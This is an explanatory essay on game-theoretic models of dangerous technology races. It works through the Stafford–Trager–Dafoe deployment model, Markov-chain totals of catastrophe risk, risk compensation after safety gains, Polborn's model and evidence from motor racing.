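Players' restraint depends on what they know about when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted exactly 15 rounds, but the AI players weren't told this, and they cooperated about 90% of the time to the end. The paper's first version measured their play against the backward-induction prediction, but the second withdrew the comparison because that prediction requires players to know which round is last. In a dangerous race, the total probability of catastrophe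 should therefore be calculated from the spread of possible lengths, but the racers' behavior depends on what they believe those lengths to be.

The equivalence with discounting also has limits in practice. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, found that more people chose to always defect when games were longer but later payoffs shrank, even though the theoretical incentives were the same. So an impatient firm in a long race may behave differently from a patient firm in a race that could end at any time.

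In a dangerous race, the possibility of disaster also makes future profits count for less. Fudenberg and Koh multiply a profit at time s by e^(−rs − Λ), where r is the discount rate and Λ is the cumulative hazard up to time s. A firm with a discount rate of 5% a year and a hazard of 10% a year therefore in effect discounts its future profits at 15% a year. If its own restraint would not remove the hazard, it has less reason to preserve a truce.

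The truce depends on the threat of retaliation against any racer that breaks it, so it cannot occur in the Markov-perfect equilibria of Stafford and colleagues, where strategies depend only on the current state of the race and not on who broke a truce earlier. Their racers may still wait for other reasons.

### When the racers' conduct decides the end

In most technology races, the racers can end the race by winning it. A more reckless version of the technology then makes each attempt more likely both to cause a disaster and to finish the race. In a given round, let d be the chance of disaster, w the chance of victory, and o the chance that an outside event ends the race. As before, rounds in which none of these happens don't affect the total probability of disaster, which is d/(d + w + o).

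| Conduct | d | w | Total if o = 0 | Total if o = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious attempts | 2% | 8% | 20% | 6.7% |
| Cautious attempts, half as often | 1% | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| Reckless attempts | 10% | 60% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Without an outside end, recklessness multiplies the risk per round by five but cuts the expected length of the race from ten rounds to 1.4, so the total risk falls. With a 20% chance of an outside end, the cautious race lasts only 3.3 rounds on average. Recklessness then shortens the race by much less, and the total risk rises. Considering only the risk per round or only the length of the race would give the wrong answer in one of the two columns.

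An outside end also makes delay useful in itself, because something else might end the race before the next attempt.

The generating-function formula no longer applies when conduct links the risk of each attempt to the number of attempts. Suppose half of all races consist of one rushed attempt with a 40% risk, and the other half consist of nine careful attempts with a 1% risk each. The true total is 24%, but the formula gives 54% if we use the average risk of 20.5% and the correct distribution of lengths. The formula overestimates the total because it applies the 20.5% average to every attempt in the long races, where the true risk is 1%.

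Stafford and colleagues' model combines both sorts of ending. In one set of their examples, each racer has a 25% chance per round of reaching the next level of knowledge, regardless of what either racer deploys. A leader one level short of mastery would need four rounds on average to reach it. But either racer can try to win sooner, and the leader sometimes chooses a riskier version to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. The model does not let a laggard give up when it falls too far behind. They expect that if it could, racers would cut the most corners around the point where the laggard is about to quit, because a little extra speed matters most there.

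## A race with repeated deployment attempts, worked through

Stafford and Trager (2022) point out in *The IAEA Solution* that many models of arms and technology races are static and have a known end, whereas real competitions last for an uncertain time that depends partly on the competitors. Later that year, they and Allan Dafoe wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Its model lets racers try again after a failed attempt, but is small enough to solve by hand once we fix what each racer does.

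### The rules

Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every round, they decide simultaneously whether to deploy and which version. A state can build any version whose capability is no higher than its knowledge level, so a state at level 2 can choose capability 2 (full implementation), 1 (partial implementation) or 0 (waiting). A state at level 1 can only deploy fully or wait.

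A version includes the procedures for using a weapon as well as its design. For example, President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded. This made a fast response more certain, but he knew it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely. Stafford and colleagues treat choices like this as trading safety for performance.

An attempt causes a disaster with probability δ₀ under full implementation and δ₁ under partial implementation, where δ₁ is smaller. Only the distance between knowledge and capability matters here. The reasoning is that a state has had the least time to test its newest version. (They cite a RAND report by Geist and Lohn, which expects the riskiest period to come immediately after AI makes a new capability possible.)

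The chance of a harmless failure depends on capability instead. It is σ₁ for a version of capability 1 and σ₂ for a version of capability 2, where σ₂ is smaller. If an attempt neither fails nor causes a disaster, it wins. With one set of values that fits the paper's assumptions, a single attempt looks like this:

| Attempt | Disaster | Harmless failure | Victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, full | δ₀ = 7% | σ₁ = 50% | 43% |
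| Level 2, partial | δ₁ = 5% | σ₁ = 50% | 45% |
| Level 2, full | δ₀ = 7% | σ₂ = 5% | 88% |
| Level 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first two rows have the same capability, but the racer in the second row understands more than it uses, so its attempt is safer.

Two restrictions preserve the trade-off. First, σ₁ + δ₀ must be below 1, so that even a racer at level 1 has some chance of winning. Second, σ₁ − σ₂ must exceed δ₀ − δ₁, which means moving from capability 1 to capability 2 removes more harmless failures than it adds disasters. The more capable version is therefore always more likely to win.

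If both racers attempt to deploy in the same round, the one with the more capable version goes first. If the two versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides the order. The second racer gets an attempt only if the first attempt fails harmlessly.

If a round doesn't end the race, each racer below level 3 independently moves up one level with probability α. Racers don't forget what they have learned, so levels never fall. A racer that reaches level 3 deploys fully in the next round and wins. If both reach it in the same round, the coin toss decides the winner, and the race ends safely in either case.

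The payoffs are the usual 0 for winning, −e for losing to a rival and −1 for a disaster, with no discount for late victories. A race that never ends has a payoff of −q, which is between the payoffs for winning and losing. A race can go on forever only if a racer reaches level 3 and then never uses what it knows, and this does not happen in any equilibrium.

In a footnote, Stafford and colleagues warn against confusing the overall disaster risk with the risk of a single attempt, which here is δ₀ or δ₁.

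### Turning the rules into a total

If the strategies are fixed and depend only on the current knowledge levels, the race is a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next step depends only on the present state. Disaster and safe victory are absorbing states, which the process can't leave. The other states are transient.

A tied tennis game works the same way. In an example from *Absorbing Markov Chains* (Yashinski, 2021), the score is deuce, so a player must get two points ahead to win, and player A wins each point with probability 0.6. Over the next two points, A wins both with probability 0.36 and B wins both with probability 0.16. Otherwise the score returns to deuce. By the ratio rule, A wins the game with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%.

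Now put both racers at level 2, the tie state, and suppose that both deploy partially in every round. (The formulas and percentages from here on are calculations from the paper's equations, not results that it reports.)

The first shot causes a disaster with probability δ₁ and fails harmlessly with probability σ₁. If it fails harmlessly, the second shot causes a disaster with probability δ₁. The risk for the round is therefore δ₁ + σ₁δ₁, or δ₁(1 + σ₁).

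The round settles nothing if both shots fail harmlessly, which has probability σ₁². After that, neither racer advances with probability (1 − α)², and the tie continues exactly as before. If at least one racer does advance, the race ends in a safe victory. So the cumulative probability P satisfies

P = δ₁(1 + σ₁) + σ₁²(1 − α)²P,

which gives

P = δ₁(1 + σ₁) / (1 − σ₁²(1 − α)²).

For two level racers who always deploy fully, the same argument gives

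P = δ₀(1 + σ₂) / (1 − σ₂²(1 − α)²).

P is the risk from a single deployment attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. That expected number is the average number of attempts in each round of the tie, 1 + σ₁, times the average number of rounds the tie lasts, 1/(1 − σ₁²(1 − α)²). A planned deployment that a rival pre-empts doesn't count as an attempt, because it never happens.

If the racers never learn (α = 0), P becomes δ₁/(1 − σ₁), which is the earlier formula d/(1 − f) in different notation. If they always learn after one round (α = 1), P falls to δ₁(1 + σ₁), the risk of the first round alone. For any learning rate between 0 and 1, P lies between these two values.

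### Two examples

Stafford and colleagues set δ₁ at 5%, σ₁ at 0.5 and α at 0.25 in the charts where they vary the full implementation risk. The risk per round is 0.05 × 1.5, or 7.5%. The tie continues with probability 0.25 × 0.5625, or about 14%. Dividing 0.075 by 0.859, the probability that the tie does not continue, gives a total risk of 8.7%.

Another chart shows a technology that is safer per attempt but much less reliable, with slow learning (δ₁ = 1%, α = 1%, δ₀ = 11% and σ₂ = 0.75). σ₁ varies, but the two restrictions above confine it to between 0.85 and 0.89. At 0.87, the risk per round is 0.01 × 1.87, or 1.87%, and the tie continues with probability 0.757 × 0.980, or about 74%. The total risk is 0.0187/0.258, or 7.2%.

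| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt risk | 5% | 1% |
| Harmless failures | 50% | 87% |
| Expected rounds in the tie | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Expected shots | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Race ends in disaster | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| Race ends with a winning partial attempt | 78.5% | 86.9% |
| Race ends by mastery | 12.7% | 5.8% |

Over the whole race, the second technology is only slightly safer than the first, even though a single attempt with it carries one fifth of the risk. Most attempts with it fail, so the race continues and the total risk reaches seven times that of a single attempt.

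Slow learning is part of the reason. If the racers in the second example learned as fast as those in the first, the total would fall from 7.2% to 3.3%. Unreliability matters more, in the sense that learning can't lower the total without it. In the first example, three quarters of all races end in the first round, so even instant learning would only lower the total from 8.7% to 7.5%.

### The riskier version can make the safer race

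If both racers in the first example deploy fully, with δ₀ at 7% and σ₂ at 0.05, the risk per round is 0.07 × 1.05, or 7.35%. The tie continues only about once in 700 rounds, so the total risk across rounds is 7.4%.

Two racers who always use the full version, with a 7% risk per attempt, are therefore less likely to end in disaster than two who always use the version with a 5% risk per attempt, whose total risk is 8.7%. The full version nearly always settles the race on the first attempt, so the expected number of attempts is 1.05 instead of 1.75. Full implementation gives the lower total risk for any δ₀ up to about 8.3%.

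The racers would agree with this ranking. If they behave alike, each wins half of the races that end safely, so each expects a payoff of −P − e(1 − P)/2. A lower P is better for both at every level of enmity, since e is below 1. Both would do better still by waiting for mastery, which would reduce P to zero, but whether they would wait depends on the game's equilibria, which this calculation does not determine.

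I don't think we should rely much on the reversal when judging real technologies, because it depends on the particular probabilities. In the second example, full implementation has a single-attempt risk of 11% and still fails harmlessly three times in four. It shortens the race to 3.9 attempts, but each attempt is eleven times as dangerous, so the total risk rises from 7.2% to 43%. Full implementation would have the lower total only if its risk per attempt were below about 1.9%.

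The reversal also depends on the rule about the first shot. Suppose instead that both racers' attempts in a round always go ahead, so that a victory by one cannot prevent a disaster by the other. In the first example, the total becomes 11.3% under partial implementation and 13.5% under full implementation, so the usual ranking returns. Full implementation is then safer only if δ₀ is below about 5.8%. Its main advantage was that the first shot usually made the second unnecessary, so its only remaining advantage is that it avoids further rounds.

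Stafford and colleagues expect that dropping the first-shot rule would not change their results qualitatively, because a racer could still pre-empt a rival's disaster in later rounds by winning now. These figures are consistent with that, since the reversal still occurs, though over a much narrower range. The full total, however, nearly doubles.

### When one racer is ahead

In the gap state, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. If the round settles nothing, three things can happen next:

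- The leader advances, with probability α. It has mastered the technology, and the race ends safely whether or not the laggard also advanced.
- Only the laggard advances, with probability α(1 − α), and the race moves to the tie state.
- Nobody advances, with probability (1 − α)², and the gap remains.

Let d be the chance of disaster in one round of the gap state, and u the chance that the round settles nothing. Then

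P(gap) = d + u[α(1 − α)P(tie) + (1 − α)²P(gap)].

There is no term for mastery because its risk is zero. Solving for P(gap) gives

P(gap) = [d + uα(1 − α)P(tie)] / [1 − u(1 − α)²].

Knowledge never falls, so a race can go from a gap to a tie but not back. We can work out the tie first and put its total into the formula for the gap. The tennis game is a little harder because a player with the advantage can fall back to deuce.

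The values of d and u depend on who deploys what. If the leader deploys partially and the laggard waits, d is δ₁ and u is σ₁. If both deploy fully, the leader has the more capable version and shoots first, so d is δ₀ + σ₂δ₀ and u is σ₂σ₁. If the leader deploys partially and the laggard fully, both versions have capability 1 and a coin toss decides who shoots first, so d is (δ₀ + δ₁)(1 + σ₁)/2 and u is σ₁².

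With the values from the first example and δ₀ at 7%, these are the totals from a gap:

| Leader in the gap | Laggard in the gap | Both, once tied | Total from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | Partial | 3.7% |
| Partial | Waits | Partial | 8.1% |
| Partial | Full | Partial | 10.9% |
| Full | Full | Full | 7.5% |

In the top row, nothing dangerous happens until the laggard catches up. The leader reaches mastery first in 57% of races, and the other 43% become ties, which carry a risk of 8.7%. In the third row, the laggard adds to the danger because its own attempt carries a risk of 7% and the tie that may follow is no safer than before.

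These rows compare fixed plans, some of which the racers would not willingly follow. At these values and an enmity of 0.3, the paper finds only one equilibrium, in which everybody always deploys fully. Racers can therefore achieve the 3.7% in the top row only if they can commit to waiting.

### The same calculation with matrices

For a model with more states, solving one equation at a time becomes tedious, and a standard method does it all at once. Take the second row of the table, where the leader deploys partially, the laggard waits, and both deploy partially once tied. The chances of moving from one state to another in a single round are:

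| From | Gap | Tie | Disaster | Safe victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 28.1% | 9.4% | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| Tie | 0 | 14.1% | 7.5% | 78.4% |

Safe victory here includes mastery, which decides the race even though the winning deployment comes one round later.

Q is the block of moves between transient states (the gap and tie columns), and R is the block of moves into absorbing states (the last two columns). LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves that the matrix N = (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, gives the expected number of rounds the process spends in each transient state. This is because N equals I + Q + Q² + …, and Qᵏ gives the probability of being in each transient state after k rounds. The product NR gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state.

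Here, a race that starts with a gap spends an average of 1.39 rounds in the gap and 0.15 rounds in the tie. Multiplying each number by the risk per round in that state and adding the results gives 1.39 × 5% + 0.15 × 7.5% = 8.1%, as before. This extends the earlier rule, that P is the risk per round times the expected number of rounds, to races where the risk changes from state to state.

By a further theorem, such a process ends with probability 1 if it can reach an absorbing state from every transient state. This condition holds in the model because α is above zero. Even if both racers wait a very long time, one of them eventually reaches level 3.

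The result depends on the starting state, however. In Yashinski's tennis game, A's chance of winning is 69% from deuce, 88% when A has the advantage and 42% when B does. In the race, under the strategies just described, the total probability of catastrophe is 8.1% starting from a gap and 8.7% starting from a tie. Within each state the race is memoryless, so the remaining risk changes only if the laggard catches up.

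### What the assumptions do to the total

In this model, learning is harmless and only deployment can cause a disaster, so Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a race in which waiting permits further learning. In their own paper, *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology instead of using it, and there is no safe finish line. If research towards level 3 could itself cause a disaster, the total probability of disaster would no longer be zero for two racers who never deployed an immature version.

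In the model, states learn nothing from failed attempts. A state whose weapon turns out to be useless has the same chance α of advancing as a state that made no attempt, and its next attempt has the same odds as the last. This assumption keeps the model's state space small, but it probably makes long series of attempts look worse than they would be if engineers learned from each failure. It could instead make them look better if the first failure showed that the design was worse than anyone had thought.

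The learning rate is fixed too, and research costs nothing. If competing became expensive enough, a state might deploy a dangerous version to end the race. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare, because states would usually look for an advantage elsewhere before research costs became unsustainable. They find it difficult to name a historical case of costs reaching that point. A cost of waiting would still affect the cumulative probability of catastrophe, because the safest strategies are attractive when waiting is free.

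The model also lets a laggard win. The size of the leader's lead doesn't directly affect whether a laggard's attempt succeeds, unless the leader attempts deployment first or has already reached level 3. A frustrated laggard therefore always has a reason to gamble on an attempt. If the leader's head start made every less advanced version of the technology useless, a laggard's attempts would add danger with little chance of ending the race.

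Disasters in the baseline model hurt both racers equally. The paper also considers private risks, where the harm falls mainly on the state that deployed. Its example is the American military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. With private risks, a racer has no reason to deploy early to prevent a rival's disaster, but it still wants to win. The paper's two main propositions still hold in this case.

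The most important assumption is that the racers can reach a safe third level by waiting. If two racers at level 2 both wait, the first reaches level 3 after 2.3 rounds on average when α is 0.25, and after about 50 rounds when α is 0.01. Payoffs don't shrink with time, so even a 50-round delay doesn't by itself reduce their payoffs.

The chance of reaching the safe level lowers the total much less when racers deploy in every round anyway. Without that chance, the total for partial implementation would be 10% instead of 8.7% in the first example, and 7.7% instead of 7.2% in the second. The difference is small because most of those races end before anyone reaches the safe level. The safe level therefore affects the total mainly by strengthening the racers' incentive to hold off deploying.

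Few real technologies have a stage at which deployment is certain to succeed and do no harm, so Stafford and colleagues also solve a version without one. In this extension, a racer at level 3 that deploys at the limit of its ability runs the same risk of disaster as a racer at a lower level that does the same, but is more likely to succeed.

Waiting then still reduces the danger but no longer removes it. Suppose two racers with the values from the first example wait until both are at level 3, and then deploy a version of capability 2. Each attempt is a partial implementation with a 5% risk of disaster and a 5% chance of harmless failure. Because the racers have nothing left to learn, the total risk of disaster is δ₁/(1 − σ₂), or 5.3%. Waiting has reduced the total risk from 8.7% to 5.3%, whereas in the baseline model it would have reduced it to zero.

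The paper reports that its results are otherwise largely similar. With one or both racers at level 3, the overall disaster risk still rises and then falls as full implementation becomes more dangerous. The extension also allows a two-level gap, between a racer at level 3 and one at level 1. Under conditions like those in the baseline model, this large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie if enmity is high and the less capable technology works fairly well. If enmity is low or that technology works poorly, the large gap is the safest of the three.

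## Why making each attempt safer can make the race more dangerous

Making each attempt safer can raise the cumulative probability of catastrophe only if racers change their strategies in response. Racers take the danger into account when they choose their strategies, so a version of the technology that seemed too dangerous to use last year may look acceptable after a safety breakthrough.

Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, meaning that a racer takes more dangerous actions because each such action has become safer. They distinguish it from moral hazard, where people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm. In their model, the disaster hurts both racers as much after the breakthrough as before, and both know exactly how dangerous every version is.

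A safety improvement therefore affects the total risk in two ways. It directly lowers the risk if the racers keep the same strategies. It can also change the risk indirectly, if a cautious set of strategies stops being an equilibrium and the racers move to a more reckless one.

### One race at different levels of risk

The clearest example in *Safety Not Guaranteed* starts with one racer ahead and an enmity of 0.3. It keeps the other values from the first example in the previous section (σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.05, δ₁ = 5% and α = 25%) but varies δ₀, the risk of full implementation. Stafford and colleagues plot the total risk in the safest equilibrium at each value of δ₀.

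| Full implementation risk (δ₀) | Leader | Laggard | Both, once tied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Full | Full | Full | 1.07 × δ₀, up to 18% |
| 17% to 21% | Partial | Waits | Full | 9.3% to 9.8% |
| Above 21% | Waits | Waits | Partial | 3.7% |

(The paper puts the boundaries at about 17% and 20%. Solving its equations gives 17.1% and 21.0%, and the other calculated figures below come from the same equations.)

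Within each row, only the direct effect operates. In the top row, lowering δ₀ by one percentage point lowers the total by 1.07 points. In the middle row, it lowers the total by only 0.14 points, because the racers deploy fully only if the laggard catches up. In the bottom row, it doesn't change the total, because nobody deploys fully.

Now suppose researchers cut the full implementation risk from 22% to 15%. The total rises from 3.7% to 16.0% because the racers switch from cautious strategies to reckless ones. At the original 22% risk, that switch adds 19.8 points, bringing the total to 23.5%. The research then lowers it by only 7.5 points. The racers' expected payoffs also fall, from −0.10 to −0.17 for the leader and from −0.27 to −0.41 for the laggard.

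The jumps occur partly because the model gives racers few options. A racer at level 2 can deploy fully, deploy partially or wait, but can't become slightly less careful. So cutting an attempt's risk from 17.2% to 17.0% nearly doubles the total risk, which nobody should expect of a real technology. With more versions available, the racers would probably adjust in smaller steps.

The size of the increase also depends on the pace of research, which the model fixes. If each racer had a 1% chance of learning per round instead of 25%, waiting for mastery would take so long that the leader would deploy partially even at a δ₀ of 22%. The same safety gain would then raise the total from 9.9% to 16.2%. This increase is much smaller than the one at 25%, because the race was not very safe before the gain. Racers in the model also can't respond to a breakthrough by putting more or less effort into research.

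### Why tied racers hold back only above 21%

Take two racers who are level and both deploy partially. Their race ends in disaster with probability 8.7%, and each loses half of the remaining races at a cost of 0.3. Each therefore expects

−0.087 − 0.3 × 0.456 = −0.224.

To see whether either would gain by deploying fully, we only need to check a change that lasts for one round, because if no one-round change can improve a plan, neither can a longer one.

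1. The racer that switches has the more capable version, so it goes first. It causes a disaster with probability δ₀, fails harmlessly with probability 5% and otherwise wins, for a payoff of 0.
2. If it fails, its rival makes a partial attempt, which causes a disaster with probability 5% (payoff −1), wins with probability 45% (payoff −0.3) and fails with probability 50%.
3. If both fail, the tie continues with probability 56%, which is worth −0.224. Otherwise somebody reaches mastery, and as each racer is equally likely to win, this is worth −0.15. The average is −0.192.
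4. The rival's attempt is therefore worth −0.05 − 0.45 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.192, or −0.281, to the racer that switched.
5. Since this happens only 5% of the time, switching is worth −δ₀ − 0.014 in all.

The racer stays with partial implementation if −0.224 is at least −δ₀ − 0.014, so δ₀ must be at least 21.0%.

At exactly 21.0%, switching raises the chance of disaster from 8.7% to 21.4% and cuts the racer's chance of losing from 45.6% to 3.4%. At this enmity a loss is 0.3 times as bad as a disaster, so the 42.2-point drop in the chance of losing offsets the 12.7-point rise in the chance of disaster. If full implementation becomes any safer, the racer does better by switching.

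The same boundary also changes what the leader does before any tie, even though the risk of its own partial version is unchanged. A partial attempt carries a 5% risk of disaster and has a 50% chance of ending the race, so it is worth making only if the expected value of waiting is below −0.05/0.5, or −0.10. When tied racers deploy fully at a δ₀ of 21%, the expected value of waiting is −0.145, so the leader makes the attempt. When they deploy partially, that value rises to −0.096 because being caught is less bad for the leader, so it waits. The total risk of disaster falls from 9.8% to 3.7%.

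At the 17% boundary, the laggard switches between gambling with its immature version and waiting. Once the laggard prefers to wait, the leader no longer has to hurry to win before the laggard does something dangerous, so the leader can use its safer version.

### What Proposition 1 establishes

Stafford and colleagues prove the reversal for racers who are level. If the partial implementation risk δ₁ is low enough and σ₁ lies in an intermediate range, there is a threshold for δ₀ with two properties:

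- Below the threshold, the minimum total rises strictly with δ₀.
- From the threshold upwards, the minimum total is a constant between 0 and 1, and this constant is lower than the value the total was approaching just below the threshold.

In the example, the total climbs to 22.1% as δ₀ approaches 21.0%, then falls to 8.7% and stays there.

These conditions are sufficient, so the pattern may also appear where they fail. For a race with a leader and a laggard, the evidence comes from numerical computation over a wide range of parameters rather than a proof. The proposition also holds with more than two racers.

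The result can fail when σ₁ is extreme, because the model's assumptions then keep δ₀ low. For example, if the less capable version fails only 20% of the time, δ₀ cannot exceed 20%. At an enmity of 0.6, tied racers hold back only if δ₀ reaches about 31%, so in this case they always deploy fully and every safety gain makes the race safer.

The proposition concerns only the riskiest version, so working on the less potent one might avoid the problem. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by making the less potent version safer, so that states substitute it for the more dangerous one. This can work very well. With δ₀ at 18%, cutting the partial risk from 5% to 2% lowers the minimum total from 9.4% to 3.2%, because tied racers give up full implementation.

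With δ₀ at 22%, however, cutting the risk of a partial attempt from 5% to 4% raises the total risk from 3.7% to 6.5%, because the leader, who had been waiting, now finds a partial attempt worthwhile. The partial risk has to fall below about 2.3% before the race is safer than it was at 5%. Making the less capable version safer can therefore also make the race more dangerous whenever somebody is holding back from using it.

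### Why lower enmity always helps

Enmity affects the total probability of catastrophe only through the racers' strategies. It determines how much risk a racer will accept to avoid losing, so higher enmity makes restraint harder to sustain. Stafford and colleagues find that the minimum total probability never falls as enmity rises, although it often stays the same.

| Enmity | Total at δ₀ = 22% | Total at δ₀ = 15% |
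|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.6 | 23.5% | 16.0% |

At an enmity of 0.15, both racers wait for mastery. If tied racers both wait, each has a payoff of −e/2. A racer that instead makes one partial attempt takes on a risk of δ₁ and has a 1 − σ₁ chance of avoiding that payoff. It waits if δ₁ is at least (1 − σ₁)e/2, which here holds when enmity is at most 0.2.

The bottom two rows show opposite effects of the same safety research. The hostile racers were already deploying fully at a risk of 22%, so the research made them safer. The friendlier racers had been holding back, and the research made them less safe by weakening that restraint. In the paper's second chart, where enmity is 0.6, everybody deploys fully until δ₀ reaches 30.5%, and the total risk peaks at 32.7% instead of 18.3%. Safety gains are therefore certain to help when δ₀ is 30.5% or lower, compared with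 17.1% or lower at the lower enmity.

Hostile racers can still compensate if the technology is dangerous enough. When δ₀ is above 33.7%, they too deploy only partially, and the total probability of catastrophe is 8.1%. Cutting δ₀ from 35% to 25% would raise that total to 26.7%.

The friendlier race is at least as safe in both columns of the table, so none of this makes hostility useful. Safety research helps the hostile racers more only because they were in much more danger to begin with.

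### When the same race has two equilibria

All these totals describe the safest equilibrium, and Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that real rivals may fail to coordinate on it.

At a full implementation risk of 18% and an enmity of 0.3, the race with a leader and a laggard has two equilibria of the kind studied. In the cautious one, the leader deploys partially and the laggard waits, and the total probability of catastrophe is 9.4%. In the reckless one, both deploy fully, and the total is 19.3%. If the leader deploys fully, the laggard's best reply is to do the same whenever it gets the chance, and if the laggard does so, the leader's best reply is to deploy fully. The cautious equilibrium disappears when the full implementation risk is below 17.1%, and the reckless one disappears when it is above 19.1%.

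In the paper's computations, the largest gaps between the safest and most dangerous equilibria occur when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate. Racers are all cautious when the temptation is weak and all reckless when it is strong, but at moderate levels a racer holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same.

Whether a safety gain backfires can depend on which equilibrium the racers were in. Tied racers at an enmity of 0.3 can always settle on full implementation, even where partial implementation is also an equilibrium:

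| Start of the race | Equilibrium at δ₀ = 22% | Total at δ₀ = 22% | Total after a cut to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Cautious | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| Tie | Reckless | 23.1% | 15.8% |
| Gap | Cautious | 3.7% | 16.0% |
| Gap | Reckless | 10.0% | 16.0% |

When the racers start tied, the breakthrough raises the total probability of catastrophe for a cautious pair and lowers it for a reckless pair. A forecaster who used only the minimum-risk equilibrium would wrongly predict an increase for the reckless pair. When one racer starts behind, the total rises for both pairs, because a laggard that was waiting starts to deploy.

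Stafford and colleagues consider only pure symmetric strategies, in which racers in the same position do the same thing and nobody randomises. They leave asymmetric, mixed and history-dependent equilibria for future work. Randomising might smooth some of the jumps, and fear of retaliation might preserve some restraint.

### When one racer is more reckless than the rest

Both racers in that model have the same enmity, but *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets players value winning differently. Each of N players decides how loosely to restrict its technology, and a looser technology is stronger in the contest that follows. If even one player crosses a hidden danger threshold, everybody suffers a catastrophe worth −1. Otherwise, a player that loses gets 0, and one that wins gets its own value v.

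The danger depends only on the technology with the loosest restrictions, so a player with tighter ones gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. That player therefore loosens its restrictions to match the loosest. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, all players are equally reckless, however much their goals differ.

How much restraint can last depends on the player with the highest v, because it has the most to gain from loosening further. If that player has no reason to loosen from a given level, neither does anyone else. No restraint at all is also always an equilibrium. Polborn, like Stafford and colleagues, focuses on the best equilibrium, and defends this by noting that it would be the only one left if players moved one after another.

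In Polborn's worked example, the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness x, as γx. In the best equilibrium, provided it is short of complete recklessness, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)kv)],

where v is the highest valuation and k measures how decisively the contest favors the stronger technology. Take two players and k = 3. If both have a v of 0.02, the probability is 1.5%. If one of them has a v of 0.3 instead, it is 16.4%, exactly as if both did. Calming the less aggressive side would achieve nothing here.

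The formula doesn't contain γ, the danger of each degree of looseness. If research halves γ, the players loosen their restrictions twice as far and the probability stays the same. This risk compensation cancels the whole safety gain but doesn't exceed it, and it stops only when the players have no restrictions left to remove. For two players with v = 0.1 and k = 3, the probability stays at 6.7% until the danger of a wholly unrestricted technology falls below 6.7%. After that, every further safety gain lowers the probability by its full amount.

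A more decisive contest makes things much worse, while additional players make them better:

| Players | k = 3 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

With many racers, a small advantage is less likely to change who wins, so there is less to gain from loosening safety standards. Polborn proves that two racers are the worst case whenever v is at most 1. A later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Polborn and colleagues has the opposite result because its firms split a fixed pool of resources. The effect of adding racers evidently depends on what they compete with, so neither result alone should guide policy.

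### How large a safety gain has to be

*Safety Not Guaranteed* describes safety gains as "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation". Attenuation is probably more common than reversal. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model of the safety-performance tradeoff, by Stafford, Trager, Dafoe and two colleagues, in which firms choose from a continuous range of performance levels. In this model, competition can erase the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but it can make the race more dangerous than before only if the breakthrough makes every level of performance safer and a particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice.

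That model also has a boundary beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Firms already at the boundary cannot convert extra safety into extra performance, so for them safety research always reduces the risk. The boundary plays the same role as full implementation in Stafford and colleagues' model and the absence of restrictions in Polborn's. In all three models, safety gains work best when racers have already stopped being careful. A small gain is most likely to leave the risk unchanged, or even increase it, when racers still have some caution to give up.

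Stafford and colleagues argue that a large enough gain in safety still helps, but that researchers should sometimes wait to share results with rival powers until the work has progressed far enough to reduce the danger substantially. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers had refrained from fielding when the paper was written in 2022, for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial advance in safety might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough while substantial risks remained.

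How much the risk must fall depends on the starting point. For cautious tied racers in the example, the full implementation risk has to fall from 22% to below 8.3% before the race is safer than before. When one racer is ahead, it has to fall below 3.5%. That is less than the 5% risk of the partial version, so making only the full implementation safer could never make up for the lost restraint. At an enmity of 0.6, by contrast, any reduction from 22% makes the race safer.

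These comparisons leave out a cost of withholding research results. Racers in the model know every risk exactly, but real racers may deploy because they underestimate the danger, and research they never see cannot correct that mistake.

### Evidence from other fields

Risk compensation comes largely from a 1975 study of American car safety rules by the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued that drivers would respond to the extra safety by taking more risks and concluded that the rules had not reduced overall harm. The evidence for this is poor. *Give PrEP a chance*, which argues against applying the concept to drugs that prevent HIV infection, states that Peltzman's results have since been proven wrong.

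Motor racing is a closer comparison because the drivers compete and the records are good. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock car series. The New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?* reports their finding that safer cars led to more reckless driving and more crashes, but fewer injuries to drivers. The riskier driving therefore offset only part of the safety gain. In Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, so riskier driving offset the whole gain.

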